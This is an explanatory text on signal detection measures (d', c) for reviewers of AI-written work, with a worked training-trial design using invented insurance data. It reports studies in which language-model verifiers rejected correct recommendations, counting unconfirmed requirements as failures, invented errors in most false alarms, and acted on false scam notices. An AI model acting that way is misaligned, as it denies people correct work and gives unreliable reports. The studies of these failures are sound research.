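Organisations also use language models to check other models' work, and the distinction between sensitivity and response bias applies to them too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with restaurant recommendations, the five models together rejected 39% of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account of its work and 60% when it gave a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity (d') rose from 2.42 to 2.66, but c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, which indicates a stronger bias towards rejection.

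The fall in c makes the change look bigger than it was, because more than half of the fall comes from the hit rate, which rose only from 98.6% to 100%. Near 100%, a tiny change in the proportion changes z a great deal, and at exactly 100% the value of z depends on the correction used. When a reviewer catches nearly every flaw, the false alarm rate is a better guide than c.

Part of the extra suspicion arose because the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described. The models gave this as their reason in about 60% of wrongful rejections. Labelling the reviews eliminated this complaint and cut wrongful rejections from 96% to 65% in the most susceptible model. Even with labels, longer accounts led the three susceptible models to reject more correct work. In many of these cases, a model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed. The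 most susceptible model was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (94.4 and 94.9 out of 100), so its confidence ratings wouldn't help filter out the mistakes. The two models that hardly changed were both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

Warnings and examples can also change a model's bias more than its sensitivity. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of genuine information and AI-written items, with or without a message beforehand. On Llama-3.1-8B, messages with AI-written examples shifted c by about 0.3 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. An unrelated message had the same effect, so the shift can't have come from the content of the examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, warnings and examples shifted c by 0.34 to 0.38 and raised the AUC by less than 0.035. But on Gemma-2-27B a bare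 warning raised the AUC by 0.061, so warnings don't always affect bias alone.

These AUCs measure only how well a model separates AI-written items from genuine information. In an audit of 150 of the AI-written items, 114 were true and none were verifiably false, so a low rating wasn't necessarily the right answer.

Kanaan and colleagues' tests of what models do are clearer because the false notices were false by design. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generate these notices, then gave five other models 196 of them, such as a bogus demand for payment, and 196 genuine ones, each with a user's request to act on it. They also further trained (fine-tuned) two models on 249 false notices, for which the right response was to refuse, and 249 genuine ones, for which it was to act. They tested these two models on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. If we count not acting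 as a flag, the results for some of the models are as follows.

| | False notices flagged | Genuine notices flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, no warning | 71% | 11% | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, warning | 93% | 52% | 1.43 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warning | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warning | 47% | 22% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 22.5% | 2.5% | 1.20 | 1.36 |
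| Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning | 72.7% | 3.4% | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before fine-tuning | 13.2% | 2.5% | 0.84 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after fine-tuning | 84.5% | 16.1% | 2.01 | −0.01 |

The warning made Gemini and Llama act less often on both genuine and false notices, and their d' fell. They may not have become worse at telling the two apart. Without a warning, Gemini refused every false request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures. When flawed items vary that much, d' tends to fall as flagging rises, as it did for the airport screeners.

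Fine-tuning on equal numbers of false and genuine notices at least doubled d' in both models. Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the models on genuine notices alone, and these acted on 97% and 99% of the real attacks because their training included no examples of refusal. The gains from balanced training were smaller when the models didn't have to rate a notice's credibility before acting. Without that step, the fine-tuned Llama refused only 29% of the attacks and Gemma 56%, and Llama's results varied a lot between training runs.

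## How to design and report a training study

Trials of training for people who check AI-written work are hard to find, so we plan one here, from the design to the results table, using an invented company and invented results. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to write one-page reports on claims. Employees read each report alongside the claim file and either flag it or pass it. The company is considering a one-hour course on spotting errors in these reports and will run a trial with 200 employees.

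### A control group that also takes a course

The researchers randomly assign 100 employees to the course and 100 to a control group, and test everyone before and after. The control group shows how much people's answers change just from taking a test twice, as happened with the Tetris players in Graham and colleagues' study.

The control group also needs an activity that employees would expect to help. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, generated data to resemble an earlier experiment, in which 106 people took emotion training, bogus training or no training and then judged whether speakers in videos were lying. In these data, both kinds of training improved sensitivity compared with none, with a probability of about 99% each. Researchers who had compared only the emotion group with the untrained group would have credited the lessons about emotion.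 (The data are synthetic, so they illustrate the risk and don't measure how large it usually is.)

In our trial, the control group spends an hour learning how the AI system works and how to word comments on its reports. Both courses open with the same warning that the reports often contain errors, but only the real course teaches people how to find them. The difference between the groups shows what the lessons add to the warning. It will understate how much the whole course changes people's willingness to flag errors, because the warning affects both groups. If the company also wants to know the effect of the whole course, the researchers need a third group that takes no course, which leaves fewer people in the other two.

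### Forty reports, each in two versions

The researchers prepare 40 sound reports and make a flawed copy of each by planting one error. Chen and colleagues built their restaurant tasks the same way, with a right and a wrong recommendation for the same request and customer reviews. The two versions of each report match in length, topic and style, so employees can't identify the flawed one by its length, for example. People remember what they have read, so each employee sees only one version of each report.

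Next, the researchers split the reports into sets A and B, with 20 in each. Half the employees in each group take set A before their course and set B after it, and the other half do the reverse. Each test has ten flawed reports and ten sound ones, and which reports are flawed varies from one employee to the next. If set B is easier, averaging the changes over the two orders cancels the difference. (Subtracting one order's change from the other's cancels the effect of the course instead, as happened in the study of intelligence analysts.)

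Each set should also have the same mix of errors. Sterchi and colleagues divided their X-ray images into four blocks, each with equal numbers of familiar and new prohibited items from every category and at every viewing angle. In our trial, each set could have equal numbers of wrong figures, unsupported claims and omitted facts, and the course could cover only half the kinds of error. We can then tell whether employees got better at finding errors in general or only the kinds they practised on.

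The errors must also be hard enough that some employees miss them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether language models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. Every model recognised nearly all of its own pairs, so the differences in d' between models came only from their false alarms. In our trial, an employee who catches all ten flawed reports before the course cannot catch more after it. The researchers should therefore try the reports on a few other employees first, and rewrite any error that nearly everybody finds or nearly everybody misses. Experts should also check the sound versions for unintended errors.

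Half the reports in every test are flawed, and the researchers tell both groups this each time so that the course is less likely to change how many errors employees expect. They also keep the share the same across tests, because Canfield and colleagues found that people may not act on a stated figure. Employees shouldn't find out which answers were right until both tests are over. However, far fewer than half of the reports may be flawed at work, so the c from the test won't show where employees set their cut-off there.

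### Ratings and pairs

For each report, employees choose one of six answers: certainly sound, probably sound, sound (a guess), flawed (a guess), probably flawed or certainly flawed. The last three count as flags. There is no middle answer, so the researchers don't have to decide how to score one. The six answers give five points on the ROC curve and let the researchers check whether flawed reports vary more than sound ones, in which case d_a is a better measure than d'.

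Besides confidence ratings, Sterchi and colleagues list three ways to get several points on the curve: changing the rewards, the instructions or the share of flawed items. Each needs a separate block of reports for every point. Ratings need far fewer reports, but they rely on the assumption that people's confidence and decisions come from the same impression of the report. The other methods record actual decisions.

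Employees who flag a report also write down what is wrong with it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models gave the right reason for 98% of the wrong recommendations they rejected, so they weren't catching errors by rejecting at random. The researchers should publish the share of hits with the right reason next to the ordinary hit rate. They should still use the ordinary hit rate to calculate d' and c, because those formulas need the same kind of answer for flawed and sound reports, and a false alarm has no right reason.

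The researchers can also use pairs, as Gray and colleagues did with faces, to largely remove the effect of willingness to flag. In this kind of test, called a two-alternative forced choice, employees see one flawed report and one sound one, and pick the flawed one. The employee compares two impressions whose centres are d' apart. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The employee picks correctly when that difference is in the right direction, so if p is the share of correct picks:

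d' = √2 × z(p)

An employee who 80% of the time correctly picks which of two reports contains an error has a d' of 1.19. The two reports have to be about different claims, because an employee given two versions of the same report could just look for the sentence that differs instead of searching for the error.

Forced choice loses little precision. For somebody with a d' of 1, 20 reports give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.6, whether the employee judges them one by one or in ten pairs. But forced choice is less realistic, because employees at work aren't told that exactly one of two reports is flawed, and it can't show how many sound reports they would flag. Some bias can also remain, as it did for Jones and colleagues' listeners, because people may favour the first or the second item. The company should therefore use single reports for the main test and add a few pairs at the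 end as a check.

### When somebody flags everything or nothing

Suppose an employee flags eight of the ten flawed reports and none of the sound ones. F is 0, so the researchers need the log-linear correction (0.5 added to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of reports of each kind):

| | Flagged | Corrected rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports | 8 of 10 | 8.5/11 = 0.773 | 0.75 |
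| Sound reports | 0 of 10 | 0.5/11 = 0.045 | −1.69 |

This gives a d' of 2.44 and a c of 0.47. If the employee had flagged one sound report, d' would have been 1.84. With ten reports of each kind, a single answer can change d' by 0.6, so one person's d' is only a rough estimate.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d'* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear correction with another common one, which replaces only rates of 0 and 1, with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of trials. In simulations of 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, cut-off and number of trials, the log-linear correction usually came closer to the true d'. On average it always underestimated d', while the other correction could overestimate or underestimate it.

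Both corrections did worse the further the cut-off was from the midpoint between the curves. When the true d' was 1 and the simulated observer flagged 95% of the noise trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of only 0.56 with 100 trials. So if a course leads people to flag nearly everything, the correction can lower their estimated d' even if they detect errors as well as before. Using the same rule for everybody on both tests is necessary, but it doesn't solve this problem. Using more reports does, and so does collecting ratings, because researchers can merge neighbouring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1.

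Other corrections may work better than the log-linear rule. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares several and finds that a "1/N" rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear rule have the lowest average squared error. The choice of correction matters less if the researchers don't calculate a separate d' for each person.

### One regression for d' and c

Instead, the researchers can analyse every answer in a single probit regression, which predicts the z of the chance that somebody flags a report. X is +0.5 if the report is flawed and −0.5 if it is sound. T is 1 if the person has taken the real course and 0 if not. Leaving out the first test for now, the regression is:

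z(chance of flagging) = b₀ + b₁X + b₂T + b₃XT

Putting in the values of X and T gives four cases:

| | Sound report | Flawed report |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | b₀ − ½b₁ | b₀ + ½b₁ |
| Trained group | b₀ + b₂ − ½(b₁ + b₃) | b₀ + b₂ + ½(b₁ + b₃) |

The left column is z(F) and the right column is z(H). d' is z(H) − z(F), so it is b₁ in the control group and b₁ + b₃ in the trained group. **The product term, b₃, is the change in d'.** c is −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, so it is −b₀ in the control group and −(b₀ + b₂) in the trained group. **The training term, b₂, is minus the change in c**, so a positive b₂ means more flagging in the trained group.

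For Reviewer A, who flagged more reports but got no better at telling flawed ones from sound ones, b₂ is 0.52 and b₃ is 0. For Reviewer B, who caught more errors without raising more false alarms, b₂ is 0.26 and b₃ is 0.52. When the false alarm rate stays the same, b₂ is half of b₃, so a significant b₂ alone doesn't show that a course made reviewers less careful about sound reports.

The meaning of b₂ depends on how X is coded. Statistical software often codes a variable with two values as 0 and 1. With that coding, b₃ is still the change in d', but b₂ is the change in z(F), which is 0 for Reviewer B. A paper that calls b₂ "the change in bias" without giving the coding is ambiguous.

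An online tutorial, *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017), shows that the regression gives nearly the same d' as the hand calculation. For one person who judged 300 words as old or new in a memory experiment, d' was 1.37 by hand and 1.38 by regression. The advantage of the regression is that it also gives a 95% interval, which here ran from 1.07 to 1.68.

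To include the first test, the researchers add terms for group and test (first or second), each on its own and multiplied by X. T is then 1 only for answers that trained employees gave after the course. Its two coefficients measure how much more c and d' changed in the trained group than in the control group.

### Why pooling and averaging mislead

So far, the regression treats all employees as identical. That is the same as pooling, which means adding up everybody's hits and false alarms and calculating one d' for the group. Suppose two employees both have a d' of 2, but one rarely flags anything (c = 1) and the other flags readily (c = −1):

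| | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious employee | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Ready flagger | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Both, pooled | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.28 |

If a course persuaded both employees to use a neutral cut-off (c = 0), each would have an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.16. The pooled d' would rise from 1.28 to 2, although neither employee had become any better at telling flawed reports from sound ones. A course that teaches everyone the same standard could easily have this effect.

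The alternative is to calculate each person's d' and average the results. That works well with plenty of data. In the memory experiment, where 48 people each judged 300 words, the average was 1.18, and a regression that allowed for differences between people gave 1.17. With only a handful of answers per person, the average depends heavily on the correction. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people chatted in groups of three and then judged whether each of their two teammates was an AI. The pooled d' was 0.117, while the average of the individual values was −0.012. With the log-linear correction, someone who judges one AI and one human can only have a d' of −1.35, 0 or 1.35. Two judgments per person therefore can't show who was good at the task, although Yan and colleagues take the tight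 cluster of individual values around zero as evidence that people were uniformly bad at it.

Both methods also ignore differences between reports. Every reviewer may flag a sound report because it contains an odd phrase, just as some people look dishonest whether or not they are lying, according to Zloteanu and Vuorre. A thousand answers about a few such reports therefore provide less evidence than a thousand independent answers would.

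The remedy is to add *random effects* to the regression. Each employee gets their own cut-off and d', and each report gets its own general level of suspiciousness. The regression treats these as draws from normal distributions and estimates how wide the distributions are. Someone with no false alarms needs no correction, because the regression combines that person's few answers with its estimates for everybody else.

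This usually makes the results less certain, but it represents the uncertainty more accurately. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's data, 106 people gave 4,240 answers, and the 95% interval for the average d' ran from −0.35 to 0.38. If all the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about five times narrower. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) provides R code for these models.

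Zloteanu and Vuorre's model lets videos differ in how dishonest they look, but not in how much training helps people judge them. In a training study, the regression should also let the effect of training vary from report to report, because a course may help a lot with wrong dates and not at all with missing facts. Otherwise, the results apply only to the 40 reports in the trial.

A simpler check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one report at a time. Chen and colleagues did this with their 19 tasks. In the full analysis, each step up in the detail of the assistant's account multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44. This figure stayed between 1.40 and 1.49 whichever task they left out.

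### How many people and how many reports

The researchers need enough data to estimate b₃, which is much harder than detecting a rise in the hit rate because b₃ is the difference between two changes, each itself a difference between two noisy d' values. The table gives approximate standard errors for b₃ and the smallest true gain the trial would detect four times out of five.

| Employees per group | Reports per test | Different reports | Standard error of b₃ | Smallest gain in d' likely to be detected |
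|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 40 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

These figures assume that gains in d' vary between employees with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the effect of the course varies as much between versions of the reports. The researchers should replace both assumptions with estimates from a pilot study. Even with different estimates, doubling the number of reports should help slightly more than doubling the number of employees. With only 40 reports, the standard error can't fall below about 0.07 however many employees take part, because the effect of the course on those particular reports may not be typical.

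Our trial has 100 employees per group and 40 reports, so it will probably miss a gain of 0.2 or 0.3. The company should know this before it pays for the trial.

### The results table

The table has a row for each group and test. Each row covers 100 employees, who together judged 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound reports, so the prevalence of flawed reports is always 50%. The hit and false alarm rates are calculated from the totals in each row, and d' and c come from the regression with random effects.

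| | Flawed reports flagged (H) | Sound reports flagged (F) | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, before | 533 (53.3%) | 181 (18.1%) | 1.20 (0.94 to 1.46) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65) |
| Control, after | 574 (57.4%) | 197 (19.7%) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.51) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.55) |
| Trained, before | 525 (52.5%) | 186 (18.6%) | 1.15 (0.89 to 1.41) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65) |
| Trained, after | 753 (75.3%) | 331 (33.1%) | 1.35 (1.09 to 1.61) | −0.15 (−0.30 to 0.00) |
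| Extra change in the trained group | +18.7 points | +12.9 points | 0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) | −0.55 (−0.73 to −0.37) |

The first column shows that employees catch 19 more errors in every hundred after the course, but the last row shows that they also flag 13 more sound reports in every hundred. The course clearly made employees more willing to flag reports (b₂ = 0.55), but its effect on their sensitivity is uncertain (b₃ = 0.15).

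A reader who calculates d' from the totals will get lower values than those in the table, such as 1.12 instead of 1.35 for the trained group after the course. The researchers should explain in a note that pooling causes this difference. They should also state that flawed reports are the signal and that a lower c means more flagging.

The ratings let the researchers compare the groups more directly, at the same false alarm rate. The control group flagged only 20% of the sound reports on the second test, but the researchers can also count the answer "sound (a guess)" as a flag. Suppose the control group then flagged 33% of the sound reports and 73% of the flawed ones. The trained group caught 75% of the flawed reports at the same false alarm rate, so the control group could have made most of the 19-point gain without the course, by flagging reports more readily.

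The nonsignificant b₃ doesn't show that the course failed to improve sensitivity. The interval includes both a loss of 0.14 and a gain of 0.44, so the course could have been slightly harmful or very good. Suppose employees wrongly flag 20% of sound reports. With the control group's final d' of 1.25, an average employee would catch 66 of 100 errors. A loss of 0.14 would reduce that to 61, and a gain of 0.44 would raise it to 80.

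To show that a course makes no useful difference, researchers must decide before they see the results which differences are too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval estimate lies within that range. Zloteanu and Vuorre use a range from −0.1 to 0.1 as an illustration, stress that it is arbitrary, and calculate the probability that each effect falls inside it. Nearly all of their estimates were too uncertain to count as either negligible or important.

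If the company regards any gain below 0.2 as useless, the standard error of b₃ would have to be about 0.06 for the trial to have a good chance of showing that a course is truly useless. None of the designs in the table is that precise. A trial needs to be larger to show that a course doesn't work than to show that a good course does.

The researchers should also publish the raw answers, with one row per answer listing the employee, report, report version, group, test and rating. Others can then repeat the analysis with a different correction, scoring rule or model, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did for the fake-news games.

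### Recovering d' and c from other papers

Most published studies have no such table, but we can often calculate d' and c from what they do give:

| What the paper gives | What we can recover |
|---|---|
| Percentage correct on flawed items and on sound items | H is the first and F is 100% minus the second, so both d' and c |
| Overall percentage correct, percentage flagged and prevalence | H and F, so both d' and c |
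| Overall percentage correct on a balanced test | Only the lowest possible d', and nothing about c |
| Percentage correct when choosing from pairs | d', but not c |
| Hit rate only | Neither |
| Mean ratings only | Neither |
| Changes in percentage points without the starting levels | Neither |

For the second row, let A be the share of correct answers, R the share of items that people flagged, and p the prevalence. Then:

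H = (A + R + p − 1) / 2p

F = (R − pH) / (1 − p)

If people got 70% right and flagged 40% of the items on a test where half were flawed, the hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, so d' is 1.09 and c is 0.29.

If the paper reports only the 70% correct, the lowest possible d' is 2 × z(0.70), or 1.05, which is the value for people with no bias. People with a strong bias would need a higher d' to get the same score. Reporting only the percentage correct may not matter much for comparing sensitivity on balanced tests. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 lie-detection experiments with 2,349 people, found that the percentage correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. But the percentage correct doesn't show whether people became more suspicious.

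Researchers need to count "not sure" answers carefully, because how they do so can change the measured bias. Yan and colleagues report all their counts. Participants answered "AI" for 217 of 685 AI teammates and 245 of 887 human ones, which gives the published d' of 0.12 and a c of 0.53. The researchers counted the 257 "not sure" answers as not saying "AI". Leaving them out keeps d' at 0.12 but lowers c to 0.37. Two studies that treated such answers differently could therefore seem to differ in bias even if their participants behaved identically.

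The same paper shows why researchers should report c and not only the older measure β. Yan and colleagues describe a "slight tendency" to call teammates human, based on a β of 1.065. But in the usual model β equals e raised to the power c × d', so when d' is close to 0, β is close to 1 however biased people are. The c for the same data is 0.53, which is a substantial bias.

Rounding matters only near 0% and 100%, where z changes quickly. A hit rate printed as 99% could correspond to any z from 2.17 to 2.58.

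A recovered d' also comes without a confidence interval. The formulas for a single observer's standard error can't provide one, because they assume that everyone in the group has the same sensitivity and cut-off. A meta-analysis may have to exclude a study if the precision of its result is unknown. *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics* (Botella and Suero, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Anastasi that had hit rates from 123 studies and false alarm rates from 127. Only 87 studies could be included in its analysis of sensitivity and 68 in its analysis of bias, mainly because many papers didn't report the variance of d'.

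Botella and Suero's method estimates the variance of d' from the number of trials and the means and variances of people's hit rates and false alarm rates. They tested it on 20 groups from seven papers that had published this variance, and the estimates were reasonably close. The method assumes that people's hit rates are unrelated to their false alarm rates, which is doubtful because people who flag more flawed items usually flag more sound ones too. Ignoring this relationship makes the estimated variance too large. In their simulations, the method was biased for individual studies, but using it in a meta-analysis gave a very accurate average d' and a confidence interval of about the right width.

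## When flagging more is worth having

A course that changes c but not d' can still help an employer, because reviewers who flag too little do better work when they flag more. Canfield and Fischhoff estimated that, for phishing, changing people's bias does more good than improving their sensitivity. Whether that holds for a particular job depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

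### Finding the best cut-off

Suppose a miss costs M and a wrong flag costs W. A reviewer looks at an item and, given how fishy it seems, the chance that it is flawed is q. Passing the item costs qM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q)W. So the reviewer should flag it when:

q/(1 − q) > W/M

The left side is the odds that the item is flawed. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before anybody looked at the item, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the height of the flawed curve at that impression over the height of the sound curve. The reviewer should therefore flag when:

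likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × W/M

The best cut-off is the point where the two sides are equal. There the likelihood ratio is β, or e raised to the power c × d' if the curves are normal and equally wide, which gives:

best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × W/M] / d'

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same formula in terms of rewards. M is the difference in reward between catching a flaw and missing it, and W is the difference between passing a sound item and flagging it, so any benefit from a catch counts towards M. They stress that a cut-off can be optimal only for a stated goal. If two thirds of the items are flawed, a reviewer who wants the most right answers should flag readily. If a wrong flag is also three times as bad as a miss, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off should be ½ × 3 = 1.5, and the reviewer should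 be slightly reluctant to flag.

Because the formula divides by d', the best c becomes extreme when sensitivity is low. Reviewer A has a d' of 0.84. If 10% of items are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, A's best c is 2.6, which means flagging two or three items in 1,000. A's evidence is so weak that even an item that looks very suspicious is probably sound.

### What A's change costs

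Suppose Reviewers A and B each check 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed.

| | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| A, after training | 70 | 338 | 17% |
| B, after training | 70 | 180 | 28% |

A's 20 extra catches come with about 158 extra wrong flags, or 7.9 for each catch. A's change is worth having only if a miss is more than about 7.9 times as bad as a wrong flag. B's change is worth having however bad each kind of error is, as long as the course isn't too expensive.

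The next table gives a weighted total of the mistakes, with each wrong flag counting as 1. The last two columns show the lowest total that A could reach by moving the cut-off, without any gain in sensitivity.

| Cost of a miss | Before training | A after | B after | Lowest cost with A's sensitivity | c needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 368 | 210 | 100 | 2.61 |
| 5 | 430 | 488 | 330 | 423 | 0.70 |
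| 10 | 680 | 638 | 480 | 638 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 1,180 | 938 | 780 | 802 | −0.95 |

If a miss costs ten times as much as a wrong flag, the course put A's cut-off almost exactly where it should be. At five times, A was already flagging slightly too much before the course. At 20 times, A should flag 72% of all items, and flagging everything unread would cost 900, which is less than A's errors cost after training. An employer in that position should probably have an expert check every item.

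We can also work out how bad a miss would have to be, compared with a wrong flag, to justify a reviewer's cut-off. A's old cut-off would be the best one if a miss were as bad as about 6.3 wrong flags, and the new one if it were as bad as about 9.8. If the real figure is 7, a small shift towards flagging would have helped, but A's shift was too big.

The same method works for the teachers in the *EduPanel* experiment, who caught 44% of the planted scoring errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. If one score in ten were wrong, their cut-off would be best if missing an error did about four times as much harm as a wrong flag. Moving to a neutral cut-off would catch about 27 more errors per 1,000 scores, with about 6.1 more wrong flags for each extra error caught. A school that thought a wrong score did ten times as much harm as an unnecessary check should welcome a course that only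 moved teachers to the neutral cut-off.

Sometimes the gain comes from flagging less. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested language models that check step-by-step solutions for errors. When the models' context included an earlier round of auditing and repair, they became more lenient, with no detectable gain in discrimination. In one comparison, the share of wrong solutions that three models caught fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points, while their false alarm rates fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points. If one solution in ten were wrong, the models would avoid roughly 20 to 80 false alarms for each additional wrong solution they missed, depending on the model. The researchers also checked 50 of one model's original false alarms by hand and found that the model had made up the error in about four out of five.

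### What a balanced test hides

When 10% of items are flawed, A adds 7.9 wrong flags for each additional catch. In general, this ratio is (1 − p)/p multiplied by the rise in F over the rise in H, where p is the share of items that are flawed. For A, the rise in F over the rise in H is 0.175/0.20.

| Share of items flawed | Precision before | Precision, A after | Precision, B after | A's extra wrong flags per extra catch |
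|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 65% | 78% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 22% | 17% | 28% | 7.9 |
| 2% | 5% | 4% | 7% | 43 |

Many tests use equal numbers of flawed and sound items, so A's extra catches seem to come with few wrong flags. On such a test, A's change would be worthwhile even if a miss were slightly less harmful than a wrong flag. In a job where one item in 50 is flawed, it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 43 times as harmful as a wrong flag. Even though B really did improve, about 14 out of 15 of B's flags would be wrong in that job.

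The invented insurance trial has the same problem. On the test, each extra catch came with about 0.7 extra wrong flags. If only 5% of the reports at work contained errors, each extra catch would come with about 13. The company needs to estimate that percentage before it can interpret the trial. It can do so by having experts check a random sample of real reports.

This calculation assumes that people flag flawed and sound items at the same rates at work as on the test, but they usually don't.

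### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1% (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

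Most of the low-prevalence effect comes from the cut-off. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets at low prevalence (1–30%) and at medium prevalence (40–60%). At low prevalence, c was 1.80 standard deviations higher, so people were much more reluctant to report a target. Sensitivity didn't change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The shift in c is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Under a leading explanation, people also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

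Reviewers are partly right to become more reluctant to flag cases as targets become rarer. If targets fall from 50% to 1% of cases, and misses and false alarms remain equally bad, the likelihood ratio at the best cut-off rises from 1 to 99. People generally move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, which Wismer and Bohil call "conservative cutoff placement". Reluctance to flag is harmful where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

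Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases were cancers.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d' | c |
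|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the clinic | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| In the test session | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

These radiologists missed nearly one cancer in three in the clinic, but only one in eight in the test session.

A change of cut-off doesn't fully explain the difference. With a d' of 1.37, radiologists who missed only 12% of the cancers would have wrongly flagged about 42% of the healthy cases, not the 27% they did flag. They may have looked more carefully during the test, or the gap in d' may be due to chance, because only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in ways other than prevalence.

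Using several reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems that look for rare events. Combining more judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. But in one study, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the miss rate didn't fall as the researchers added judgements. When most people miss a target, a majority vote misses it too. In that situation, a course that only made people readier to flag could be very useful.

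Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories and began to count more doubtful items as belonging to a category when it became rarer. Reviewers of reports rarely hear whether each decision was right, so it's hard to predict whether a shift from training will wear off at work. Researchers would have to measure it there, for example by slipping known cases into the workflow as Evans and colleagues did.

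### Costs that trials rarely count

Trials that count only caught errors leave out the harm done by wrong flags. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But pooling the systems' comments also pools their mistakes, and Litvak didn't measure false positives, so an editor can't tell from these results how many wrong comments would come with the 22 extra catches.

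The most obvious drawback of a wrong flag is the time spent checking it. Suppose each flag takes 15 minutes to check. Checking A's flags then takes about 58 hours per 1,000 items before the course and about 102 after it, so each extra error caught takes 2.2 more hours. If the team only has time to check 250 flags and picks them at random, it will find about 43 errors after A's course, fewer than the 50 it found before.

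Reviewing itself can also take longer. When Sterchi and colleagues told airport screeners to flag more, the screeners took about four seconds longer on each harmless bag they passed, which could add more than an hour over 1,000 bags. Their false alarm rate also rose by 16 percentage points. If one bag in 1,000 held a prohibited item of a familiar kind, staff would have to search about 1,450 extra bags by hand to find one more of these items. An airport might accept that many extra searches to find a bomb but not to find a pair of scissors.

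Wrong flags also hurt the people whose work or health is in question. An author may lose a publication, and a customer may wait weeks for an insurance payment. Kunar and colleagues cite research showing that women recalled unnecessarily after a mammogram can be anxious for up to a year and are more likely to delay or decline later screening. So a false alarm can lead to a missed cancer later, which a single test session can't measure.

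Colleagues may respond in the same way, by taking flags less seriously. After the course, about five of every six flags that A raises are wrong. If A's colleagues start to dismiss three flags in ten without checking them, they will correct 49 errors per 1,000 items, one fewer than before the course. B's colleagues have less reason to do this, because B's precision went up.

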